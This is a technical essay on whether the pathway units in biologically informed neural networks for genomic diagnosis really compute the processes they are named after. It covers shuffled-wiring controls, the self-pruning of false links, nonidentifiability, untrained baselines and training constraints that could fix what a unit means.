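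The 30 runs used different random starts, but all of these networks trained on the same patients and were tested on the same 102 others. The significance test therefore can't show whether the result would hold if the data were divided differently. Caranzano and colleagues did vary the division, and for P-NET they found differences of only 0.003 to 0.012 in AUC, none significant.

The two teams may also have shuffled differently. Most pathways in Reactome's hierarchy have a single parent, so there is only about one link per pathway. If these links are scattered completely at random, about 37% of the pathways have no link to the layer above. These missing links could worsen predictions even if the biology didn't matter. Pedersen and colleagues report that they preserved the number of weights and the sparsity, which doesn't rule this out. They also found that P-NET predicted about as well with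 two hidden layers as with six, so most of the hierarchy isn't needed for accuracy.

Other evidence comes from comparisons with dense networks. Selby and colleagues cite a drug-response model called PBAC that became less accurate without its biological mask, and a single-cell study in which networks with biological links outperformed fully connected ones. The dense networks lacked both the biology and the sparsity, so neither result shows that choosing links by biology works better than deleting them at random.

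Simulated data can show what an ontology could do if it were complete. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, wired a network to match a simulation of how plants grow side shoots. In the simulation, 1,600 genes act through four substances, including the hormone auxin, and the researchers knew every link. The wired network had a much lower error than conventional neural networks. This comparison also lacks a shuffled version, but it suggests that wiring can help when it is correct. On real maize data, where the links were only partly known, the wired network beat the standard linear method in most groups of plants.

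Kang and colleagues' penalised network and GRAM also performed better with real links than with randomised ones. But GRAM uses its hierarchy to share data among diagnoses, whereas a pathway network gets a measurement of every gene for every patient and has less need for such sharing. How much an ontology helps prediction may therefore depend on what the model uses it for, although these studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

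### What happens to false links in a real network

In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added false links to a correct network instead of replacing its real ones. Their model, LEMBAS, simulates how signals travel through a cell, and its links stand for documented interactions between molecules. It takes the substances that stimulate the cell as input and outputs the resulting activity of the cell's transcription factors.

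The team added 100 random links to each network before training and then checked how large their weights became. They call it self-pruning when training leaves the added links with smaller weights than the documented ones. To measure it, they plot $F(w)$, the share of links with a weight no larger than $w$, ignoring signs. The area between this curve and the line at 1 equals the average size of the weights. Their measure, the relative residual area (RRA), divides the area for the added links by the area for the documented links:

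$$\text{RRA} = \frac{\int_0^\infty \big(1 - F_{\text{added}}(w)\big)\,dw}{\int_0^\infty \big(1 - F_{\text{documented}}(w)\big)\,dw}$$

If the added false links have weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the documented ones have weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the averages are 0.1 and 0.3, so the RRA is 0.33. An RRA of 0 means that training removed the false links, and an RRA of 1 means that they have the same average weight as the documented ones.

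They used three datasets. Two record how macrophages, a type of immune cell, respond to stimulation. The smaller covers 23 conditions, and the larger covers 59 substances, each with and without a bacterial molecule that provokes inflammation. LEMBAS generated the third dataset from a known network, so every added link was known to be false. For each dataset, they trained 50 networks at each of three L2 penalty strengths.

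The RRA was below 1 in seven of the nine combinations and lowest for the simulated data. The added and documented links started with similar weights that diverged during training, so the difference came from learning. Stronger penalties tended to increase pruning.

The two exceptions were the weaker penalties on the larger macrophage dataset. The middle-strength penalty, one of these two, gave the best predictions for that dataset, so tuning the penalty for accuracy alone would have produced a network that kept its false links.

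"Pruning" also overstates what happened. The false links became weaker on average, but the team found no threshold below which they could safely delete links in all their datasets. An RRA below 1 doesn't guarantee that the true links survived, since training could shrink many of them too, as long as it shrank the false ones more. In the simulated data, networks with a lower RRA tended to have weights closer to the true ones, but the correlation was only −0.38. Nordenstorm and colleagues therefore treat self-pruning as a sign about the network as a whole, not as evidence about any single link.

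These results are compatible with the shuffling experiments, because training can favour true links over false ones when a network has both, and still produce good predictions when it has only false ones. Suppose we add a false link from OGG1 to "mismatch repair" in the toy network. OGG1 already reaches the output through "base-excision repair", so the new link is redundant, and a penalty can shrink it with little effect on the predictions. If we instead shuffle all the links, OGG1's only route to the output may run through "mismatch repair". Training then has to keep that link if OGG1 helps to predict the disease.

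The tasks differ too. LEMBAS predicts the activity of many transcription factors under many kinds of stimulation, so it matters which molecule affects which. Most of the networks that Caranzano and colleagues tested produce a single answer, such as a diagnosis, and a gene can contribute to it through almost any unit. Neither team ran the other's test, but shuffling all of LEMBAS's links and adding false links to P-NET would show how much of the difference in results comes from the type of network.

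### Gaps, overlaps and revisions in the ontologies

Caranzano and colleagues suggest that real pathways may fail to help because the databases are too incomplete or noisy. They also mention superposition, in which a unit combines unrelated signals and so wouldn't match its pathway however accurate the database was.

PINNet has 8,922 genes but only 7,095 links between genes and pathways, so at least 1,827 genes (20%) have no link. The true share must be higher because many genes have several links. A network wired strictly by pathway can't use the unlinked genes. Shuffling the links connects some of them, so a random network may gain useful genes while it loses the biology. These effects could cancel out, and equal accuracy would then understate what the pathways contribute.

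**Well-studied genes.** PathDNN's genes belong to an average of 8.4 pathways each, but the median is 3, which shows how unevenly databases cover genes. Some genes take part in more processes and some have attracted more research, and link counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Nordenstorm and colleagues found that links with more supporting publications tended to get larger weights in LEMBAS. They see this as a sign that the weights are meaningful, which is reasonable because a well-documented interaction is more likely to be real. But it may also mean that the model is more likely to give too little weight to real interactions that have been little studied.

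PathDNN's 323 pathways contain 33 genes on average. They share most of these genes, since only 1,278 distinct genes account for all 10,695 memberships. A disease that alters a handful of genes therefore changes the inputs of many pathways at once, and training can lead the model to rely on any of them. Pruning rules like those in *Discovering the mechanism of action of drugs with a sparse explainable network* compare a term only with its own children, so two terms in separate branches of the Gene Ontology can still share most of their genes.

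**Static pathways.** A database lists an interaction once, although it may occur only in certain tissues or at certain stages of a disease. Nordenstorm and colleagues expect many of the documented links in their network to be inactive in macrophages, because the list combines findings from many cell types. On the smaller macrophage dataset, the strongest penalty gave the best predictions, as we'd expect if much of the network was irrelevant there. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show what share of the links was inactive. MPVNN is meant to solve this problem by using patients' mutations to create altered versions of a pathway, but random links still did slightly better on average.

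The choice of database can also affect predictions for individual patients. Pedersen and colleagues compared P-NET with a network built on HumanBase, a database of gene interactions in particular tissues. The two were almost equally accurate overall, but their predicted probabilities differed by at least 10% for 50 of the 102 test patients. The networks also had different designs, so the databases may account for only part of this difference.

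**New releases.** An update to the same database can change an explanation without any change to the model. In the earlier enrichment example, a unit earned the label "DNA repair" because 3 of the 4 genes on its list were among the term's 5, an overlap with a probability of 0.032. Suppose the next release adds another of the dataset's 20 genes to the term, one that isn't on the unit's list. The probability becomes

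$$\frac{\binom{6}{3}\binom{14}{1} + \binom{6}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}} = \frac{280 + 15}{4{,}845} \approx 0.061$$

which is above the threshold of 0.05, and the unit loses its name. With thousands of genes, one annotation matters far less, but a release can change many at once. There seems to be no published estimate of how often this alters the explanation of a clinical model.

A wired network has the opposite problem, because its names stay fixed when the ontology changes. If curators remove a gene from a process, the link remains in the hospital's model until someone rebuilds and retrains it. A replicate trained on the new release could rank other processes highest, and the hospital would have to work out whether the corrected link or a different random start caused the change.

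## Does a labelled unit compute what its label says?

Even a complete and current ontology would supply only the units' names. The trained weights determine whether a unit named "mismatch repair" tracks mismatch repair, and few developers have checked. Bourgeais and colleagues checked Deep GONet, which they trained with a penalty on links that GO doesn't support. They gave it the genes of one GO term at a time and looked at which units responded.

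The published results cover the first hidden layer, which has 1,574 units. Each unit's term has its own set of probes, with a median of 8 and a maximum of 1,357. To test a set, the team kept each sample's real values for those probes and replaced all the others with zero, the average in their standardised data. They did this for every test sample and averaged each unit's activation. A unit passed if its own probes activated it more than any other set did.

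| Response of the unit | Number of units |
|---|---|
| Strongest for its own term | 850 |
| Active for its own term, which ranked 2nd to 16th | 121 |
| Silent for its own term, active for at least one other | 12 |
| Silent for every term | 591 |

54% of all the units passed, or 86% of the 983 that responded to anything. The units that responded to nothing mostly had low importance scores, and Bourgeais and colleagues reasonably suggest ignoring them, since they would rarely appear in an explanation. But we can't conclude much when a process is missing from an explanation, because training may have left its unit unused while its genes affected the prediction through other units.

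The clearest failure is the chemokine unit, GO:0071644, which ranked 15th in importance but did not respond to its own two probes. The links from these probes have weights of 0.1 and 0.04, while the unit's 890 strong unsupported links have weights of about 0.01 each. If all these weights are positive and every probe is one standard deviation above average, the two chemokine probes contribute 0.14 to the unit's total input, or about 1.5%, and the others contribute 8.9.

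Bourgeais and colleagues think the other probes, most of which have no GO annotation, supply unknown biological information. That information might instead reflect how laboratories prepared their samples, because the dataset combines samples from many experiments with different protocols.

### How much of the success does the penalty guarantee?

The penalty makes it easy for a unit to pass, whatever the unit does for the diagnosis. In the network that Bourgeais and colleagues tested, supported weights were about 1,000 times larger on average than unsupported ones. Suppose a unit has 8 probes of its own, each with a weight of 0.05, and each of its unsupported links has a weight of 0.00005. If every probe has a value of 1, the unit's own set produces a total of 0.4, while eight unrelated probes produce 0.0004 and even an unrelated set of 1,357 probes produces only 0.07.

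If the team had shuffled the GO annotations before training, the penalty would have protected the shuffled links, and most active units would probably have responded best to their shuffled gene sets. The 850 successes therefore show that the penalty worked, but not that the units learned anything about the processes they are named after. The test would be even less informative in a strictly wired network, where a unit has no links to genes outside its term.

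Some of the 121 near misses may not be real failures either. Suppose a unit named "mismatch repair" has a weight of 1 for MLH1 and −0.5 for MSH6, and both genes have a value of 1. Its own gene set gives an activation of 0.5, but another term's set, which includes MLH1 but not MSH6, gives 1. The unit's own term then ranks second, although the unit uses only mismatch repair genes.

The test also removes nearly all of the input that the unit receives in practice. Deep GONet's unsupported links have about twice as much total weight as its supported ones, so in a real patient a unit's activation could depend largely on probes that the test set to zero. We could help detect this by reversing the test, setting a term's own probes to their average values and keeping all the others. If the unit's activation hardly changes, its name is misleading even if it passed the original test.

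Despite these weaknesses, the test was worth running, because it caught the chemokine unit.

### Two changes that leave the predictions the same

A unit can receive input from the right genes and still not measure the process it is labelled with, because the training loss of a strictly wired network depends mainly on its predictions, and very different internal values can produce the same predictions. This problem, called nonidentifiability, also affects GRAM's attention weights.

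The simplest case is a change of scale. In the toy network, the "mismatch repair" unit has weights of 0.5 for MLH1 and 1 for MSH6. For a patient with values of 2 and 1, its activation is 2. Its link to "DNA repair" has a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3 to that unit. Now multiply both incoming weights by 10 and divide the outgoing one by 10:

$$0.15 \times \max(0,\; 5 \times 2 + 10 \times 1) = 0.15 \times 20 = 3$$

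The contribution is still 3, and every other patient's contribution is also unchanged. (If the unit had a bias, we would multiply that by 10 too.) But the activation has risen from 2 to 20, so its size can't indicate how much mismatch repair is taking place. P-NET's units use the hyperbolic tangent, which doesn't allow this exact rescaling. However, the sign of such a unit is arbitrary, as Fortelny and Bock noted for their own networks, so a high activation could mean the pathway is more or less active than usual.

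Overlapping pathways cause a more serious problem. Suppose a gene called LIG1 belongs to both "mismatch repair" and "base-excision repair". The output is the sum of the two units:

$$y = \max(0,\; \text{MLH1} + u \cdot \text{LIG1}) + \max(0,\; \text{OGG1} + v \cdot \text{LIG1})$$

As long as both units are active, this equals MLH1 + OGG1 + ($u$ + $v$) × LIG1, so $u$ and $v$ affect the prediction only through their sum. If the correct sum is 2, network M might send all of LIG1's signal through mismatch repair ($u$ = 2, $v$ = 0), while network B sends it all through base-excision repair ($u$ = 0, $v$ = 2).

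| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| MLH1, OGG1, LIG1 | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Mismatch repair in network M | 5 | 3 |
| Mismatch repair in network B | 1 | 3 |
| Output of either network | 6 | 4 |

The networks make the same predictions for both patients but rank them differently on mismatch repair. For Anna, 5 of the 6 points come from the mismatch-repair unit in network M and from the base-excision-repair unit in network B. Each explanation is faithful to its own network, but if we take a unit's activation as a measurement of the process it is named after, at least one explanation must be wrong about Anna's cells.

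Importance scores differ in how well they withstand the two changes:

| Quantity | Rescaling a unit | Moving LIG1 between units |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the unit | Change | Change |
| The unit's activation | Changes | Changes |
| Effect of adding 0.001 to the activation | Changes | Stays the same |
| The unit's LRP score | Stays the same | Changes |
| Effect of switching the unit off | Stays the same | Changes |
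| LRP scores of the genes | Stay the same | Stay the same |

Rescaling doesn't affect LRP because LRP uses activations multiplied by outgoing weights, and that product stays the same. Adding a fixed 0.001 to the activation, as Fortelny and Bock did for their importance score, has a tenth of the effect after the example unit is rescaled by 10. In this example, only the gene scores stay the same under both changes. Anna's are 1 for MLH1, 1 for OGG1 and 4 for LIG1 in either network.

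When Nordenstorm and colleagues rewrote the software for LEMBAS, their signalling model, and altered the penalty on its weights, the weights shifted noticeably but the model predicted about as well as before. They consider the old and new weights about equally useful for interpretation, because neither set is known to be the true one.

### Could enough data reveal the right weights?

Network M and network B would give different outputs for some patients. Suppose Anna's OGG1 value were −3, far below average, instead of 1. In network M, the base-excision unit would be inactive and the output would be 5. In network B, LIG1 would keep that unit active at −3 + 4 = 1, and the output would be 2. If the training data included enough such patients, the network with the right answers would have the lower cross-entropy.

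Mathematicians have turned this into a way of recovering weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) reconstructs the weights of networks whose units replace negative totals with zero, using the boundaries at which the units switch on or off. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) identifies a simple exception. If a unit in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, its output is always zero, because the activations it receives are never negative. The sizes of the unit's weights therefore can't be worked out from the network's predictions.

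These results assume much more information than a hospital has. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) describes copying an unknown network by choosing inputs, recording its outputs and training other networks on them. A copy that gives the same output as the original for every possible input will contain the original's units, apart from harmless differences such as scale. But researchers can't choose a patient's gene activity. They have perhaps a thousand patients, in whom the activity of many genes rises and falls together, and most combinations of values never occur.

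Overlap and correlation are also obstacles in theory. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) examines when a network's output can be divided uniquely among its sources. One condition is that the sources' contributions can be told apart. The paper derives this condition for sources that are independent and act through separate sets of variables. Pathways in databases rarely meet either requirement. For example, PathDNN's 323 pathways share most of their genes.

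### The teacher–student study

A preprint from May 2026, *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, tests whether training finds the right internal values under ideal conditions. Patient data cannot be used for this test because no one knows the right values. Instead, a teacher network, constrained by an ontology and given known weights, calculates an outcome for each input. A student network with the same sparse wiring learns its weights from the teacher's inputs and outputs. The data contain no noise, and the student is the correct type of model for the task.

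According to the abstract, a student can reproduce the teacher's outputs perfectly without recovering either the weights between genes and pathways or the activations of the pathway units. This happened in classification, regression and survival prediction, and with different biological structures and network depths. Gaps in an ontology can't explain the result, because the student's wiring is correct by design. More patients of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because the student's predictions are already perfect.

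How damaging the result is depends on how the study measured recovery, which isn't in the abstract. If it compared raw values, rescaling a unit would count as a failure even though patients with higher pathway activity would still have higher activations. If it used correlations across patients, failure would mean the student ranked patients differently from the teacher, as networks M and B do with Anna and Ben. The abstract also has no figures for error size or overlap between pathways. There seem to be no published replies or independent replications yet.

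The preprint argues that its set-up matches standard practice because widely used models don't constrain pathway weights or activations through their training loss. This is mostly right, but P-NET and DCell have extra outputs that train hidden units to predict the outcome directly. These outputs restrict what the units can compute, so the study's findings may not apply exactly to those two models. However, the extra outputs train a unit to predict the outcome rather than to represent the process it is named after, so there is little reason to expect them to make the unit match its name better.

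Training runs can reach similar solutions even when a model is nonidentifiable, because training may favour one solution over others. Many of P-NET's units had similar scores across its replicates. But if training favours the same wrong solution each time, retraining won't reveal the error.

Claims about genes are easier to justify than claims about pathways. If a network's outputs are right, we can change a gene's input and see how the prediction changes, without relying on the names or values of hidden units. This follows from the recovery of the outputs, though the abstract doesn't report a separate test of gene scores. SHAP scores for genes also depend only on outputs, so two networks that agree on every input have the same scores. But SHAP creates artificial patients by combining one person's gene values with other people's, and two networks that agree on all real patients may disagree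 on these.

P-NET's result for MDM4 is a claim about a gene, so it doesn't depend on recovering the right pathway activations. Concluding that p53 signalling was overactive in a patient because its unit had a high activation would require those activations to be right. Strict wiring guarantees only that a unit labelled "mismatch repair" computes some combination of the genes annotated to mismatch repair.

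### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

The problem becomes more obvious when a network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. They intended the experiment as a warning about this kind of analysis.

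The paper produces a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. Many patterns in the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews correlate with whether a review is positive, at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple tests should remove these weak correlations, but the paper deliberately omits it to recreate the original mistake.

A second experiment shows why the correction isn't enough. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a layer's activations. With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing. But when the researchers also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer. The words of a review already contain information about its sentiment,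 and random layers preserve much of it.

The same comparison can produce a positive result. In predicting the latitude and longitude of places from another language model's activations, the later layers of the trained model clearly outperformed those of random copies. Outperforming random copies is better evidence of learning than outperforming a guess.

To turn this comparison into a test, we count how many of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained network:

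$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a trained "mismatch repair" unit has a correlation of 0.6 with a laboratory measurement of mismatch repair, and 3 of 100 untrained copies have a correlation at least as high. Then $p$ = 4/101, or 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

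This control is especially important for wired networks. Before training, a "mismatch repair" unit is already a random combination of mismatch repair genes. If those genes rise and fall together and most of the random weights are positive, the unit's activation will follow the process reasonably well. The name may then describe the unit fairly because curators chose the right genes, so the match is not evidence that the network learned anything about the disease.

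The right control for Deep GONet's mask test would be a network trained with shuffled annotations, which keeps the penalty but removes the annotations' biological meaning. Random weights would be the wrong control, because the penalty would make the trained network easily do better. Before training, the weights of supported and unsupported links have the same typical size, so units should have no strong preference for their own probes.

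Other explanation methods have the same weakness. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* notes that even untrained networks can produce meaningful-looking saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that seem to matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. These findings are a good reason to compare Kendiukhov's atlas of gene features with an untrained baseline.

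*Critical assessment in the age of AI* (2026) recommends interpretability partly because it lets us judge a model's reliability by its consistency with prior knowledge. But if the names of the model's units and the links between them come from that same knowledge, some consistency is guaranteed before training starts.

### Changing a unit and predicting the result

Researchers can test whether a unit matters to a prediction by changing its activation and observing the output. The simplest change is to switch the unit off by setting its activation to zero. In the toy network, "DNA repair" receives 1.5 × 2 = 3 from "mismatch repair" and −1 from "base-excision repair". Switching off "mismatch repair" leaves "DNA repair" with a total of −1, which it replaces with zero, so its activation falls from 2 to 0.

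Switching off one unit at a time can miss units that matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two units, A and B, that both copy a yes-or-no input. The output is "yes" if at least one of them is "yes". When the input is "yes", switching off either unit alone changes nothing because the other is still on, so we would conclude that neither matters. The same thing could happen in an ontology-constrained network when two pathways share the gene that drives a prediction.

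Keeping only A or only B also reproduces the right output for every input. Three explanations therefore fit equally well: the model uses only A, only B, or both. Preferring short explanations rules out the third, which is the true one, and gives no basis for choosing between the other two.

Switching a unit on resolves this. If the input is "no" and we set A to "yes", the output becomes "yes", whereas an explanation based on B alone predicts that it will stay "no". Setting B to "yes" instead rules out the explanation based on A alone, leaving only the correct one. According to the paper, this test was easy to find because we knew which change would separate the explanations. In a large network, two units may back each other up only for certain patients, and how to find the right test is unsolved.

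Even complete access to a small network may not be enough to identify a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". It then searched for sub-networks that could compute XOR by themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many incompatible explanations remained, even among the smallest ones that fit. A clinical network has thousands of units, so even when one explanation of how it works is convincing, there may be many competing explanations that no one has looked for.

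A stricter version of the test replaces a unit's activation with its value from another patient. The researcher first uses the explanation to predict the new output, then makes the change. If another patient's "mismatch repair" activation is 1, putting it into the toy network should change "DNA repair" from 2 to 1.5 × 1 − 1 = 0.5. This is more realistic than switching a unit off because the new activation comes from a real patient, though the resulting combination of activations may still be one that no patient has.

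The size of a weight can sometimes replace such a test. Nordenstorm and colleagues set individual weights in LEMBAS to zero and found that larger weights generally had larger effects on the output, especially when training used a strong L2 penalty. Without such a penalty, rescaling would make comparing weights by size less reliable. They also note that reducing the influence of false links is a necessary but not sufficient test for this kind of model, and that perfect recovery of the true network is unlikely.

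These changes to a unit can't show that its name is right, because renaming the unit wouldn't alter the results. To test the name, a researcher also has to change the network's inputs. Raising the values of mismatch repair genes should change the unit in the direction given in the explanation, and raising those of unrelated genes should leave it nearly unchanged. The mask test did part of this for Deep GONet but didn't trace the effect to the diagnosis.

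Even then, the researcher has tested only a list of genes. A cell can have a highly active MLH1 gene and still fail to repair mismatches, for example because a mutation has damaged the protein, so someone has to measure the repair process itself.

### Comparing a unit with a measurement

A laboratory can measure proteins, their phosphorylation, or the result of the labelled process in the same cells that supply the network's inputs. If the label is right, the unit's activation should correlate with that measurement in samples the network didn't train on. Such comparisons are still rare, though Kuenzi and colleagues made them for some of DrugCell's processes.

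Networks M and B make the same predictions for Anna and Ben, so checking the networks' accuracy on these two patients cannot distinguish M from B. A laboratory measurement could help, because finding more mismatch repair in Ben's cells than in Anna's would favour network B.

A high correlation doesn't by itself show that the network has learned to represent the process, because a crude average of the term's genes might correlate just as well. The unit should predict the measurement better than that average. It should also correlate more strongly with mismatch repair than with other processes. In tumours, for example, many processes increase together when cells divide quickly, so a unit that tracks cell division could correlate with nearly all of them.

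The comparison can also show whether the sign is right. If the unit's activation falls as mismatch repair increases, a physician who reads high activation as high repair will be misled, even if the network's predictions are excellent.

### Constraints that could fix a unit's meaning

Measurements after training can show that a unit does not compute what its label says. To prevent this, developers need to change the model or its training so that fewer internal solutions fit the training data.

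Scale and sign are the easiest to fix. An ordinary L2 penalty favours one scale over others. In the rescaling example, the squares of the three weights add up to 3.5 before rescaling and about 125 after. A developer could also require each unit's incoming weights to have the same total size. Allowing only positive weights fixes the sign, but it prevents the model from representing genes that suppress a process. These rules make units easier to compare, but they don't favour either network M or network B, whose weights are all zero or positive and have the same squares.

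A developer could stop a signal from moving between pathways by assigning each gene to only one pathway. If LIG1 belonged only to "mismatch repair", network B would be impossible. But the model would then omit LIG1's role in base-excision repair, and the explanation would be stable partly because the ontology was wrong. Dropout is a less drastic option that encourages the network to divide a shared signal between pathways, but an even split may be just as inaccurate.

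Another possibility is to rely on sparsity in the biology, where only a few hidden factors are active in each patient. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study when a network trained to predict labels can recover the hidden factors behind them. In the setting where the factors cause the labels, a further step called sparse dictionary learning can recover each factor perfectly if few factors are active at once and the links between factors and labels satisfy the spark condition. Sparse autoencoders are a form of sparse dictionary learning.

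The spark condition, in its usual form, requires that any $2k$ factors have linearly independent effects on the labels, where $k$ is the largest number of factors active at once. A model with a single output for "cancer" or "healthy" can't meet this condition, even if only one factor is active per patient. Each factor's effect on one label is a single number, such as 3 for cell division and 2 for inflammation, and any two single numbers are multiples of each other. A score of 6 could therefore come from two units of cell division or three of inflammation.

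Training a network to predict many outcomes, as with LEMBAS, could help because it gives the network more information to separate one process from another. This may still fail, since real cells run many processes at once and the factors may not be sparse.

The most direct constraint is to train the unit on measurements of its process. For each patient $s$ with a measurement $m_s$, the developer adds the squared difference from the unit's activation $a_s$ to the training loss:

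$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda \sum_s (a_s - m_s)^2$$

Suppose the laboratory's values for mismatch repair are 1 for Anna and 3 for Ben, on the same scale as the unit. Network M has activations of 5 and 3, so its added loss is 4² + 0² = 16 when $\lambda$ = 1. Network B has activations of 1 and 3, so its added loss is zero. Training now favours network B, although the two networks predict equally well. Measuring one pathway also determines the other in this example, because $u$ and $v$ must add up to 2.

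This makes the pathway unit a supervised concept, so it also risks leakage. Developers would need to hold out some measurements to check the unit against, and to test whether the diagnosis stays as accurate when the measured value replaces the unit's activation. The measurements don't have to cover every patient, but hospitals rarely have any for the processes these units are named after.
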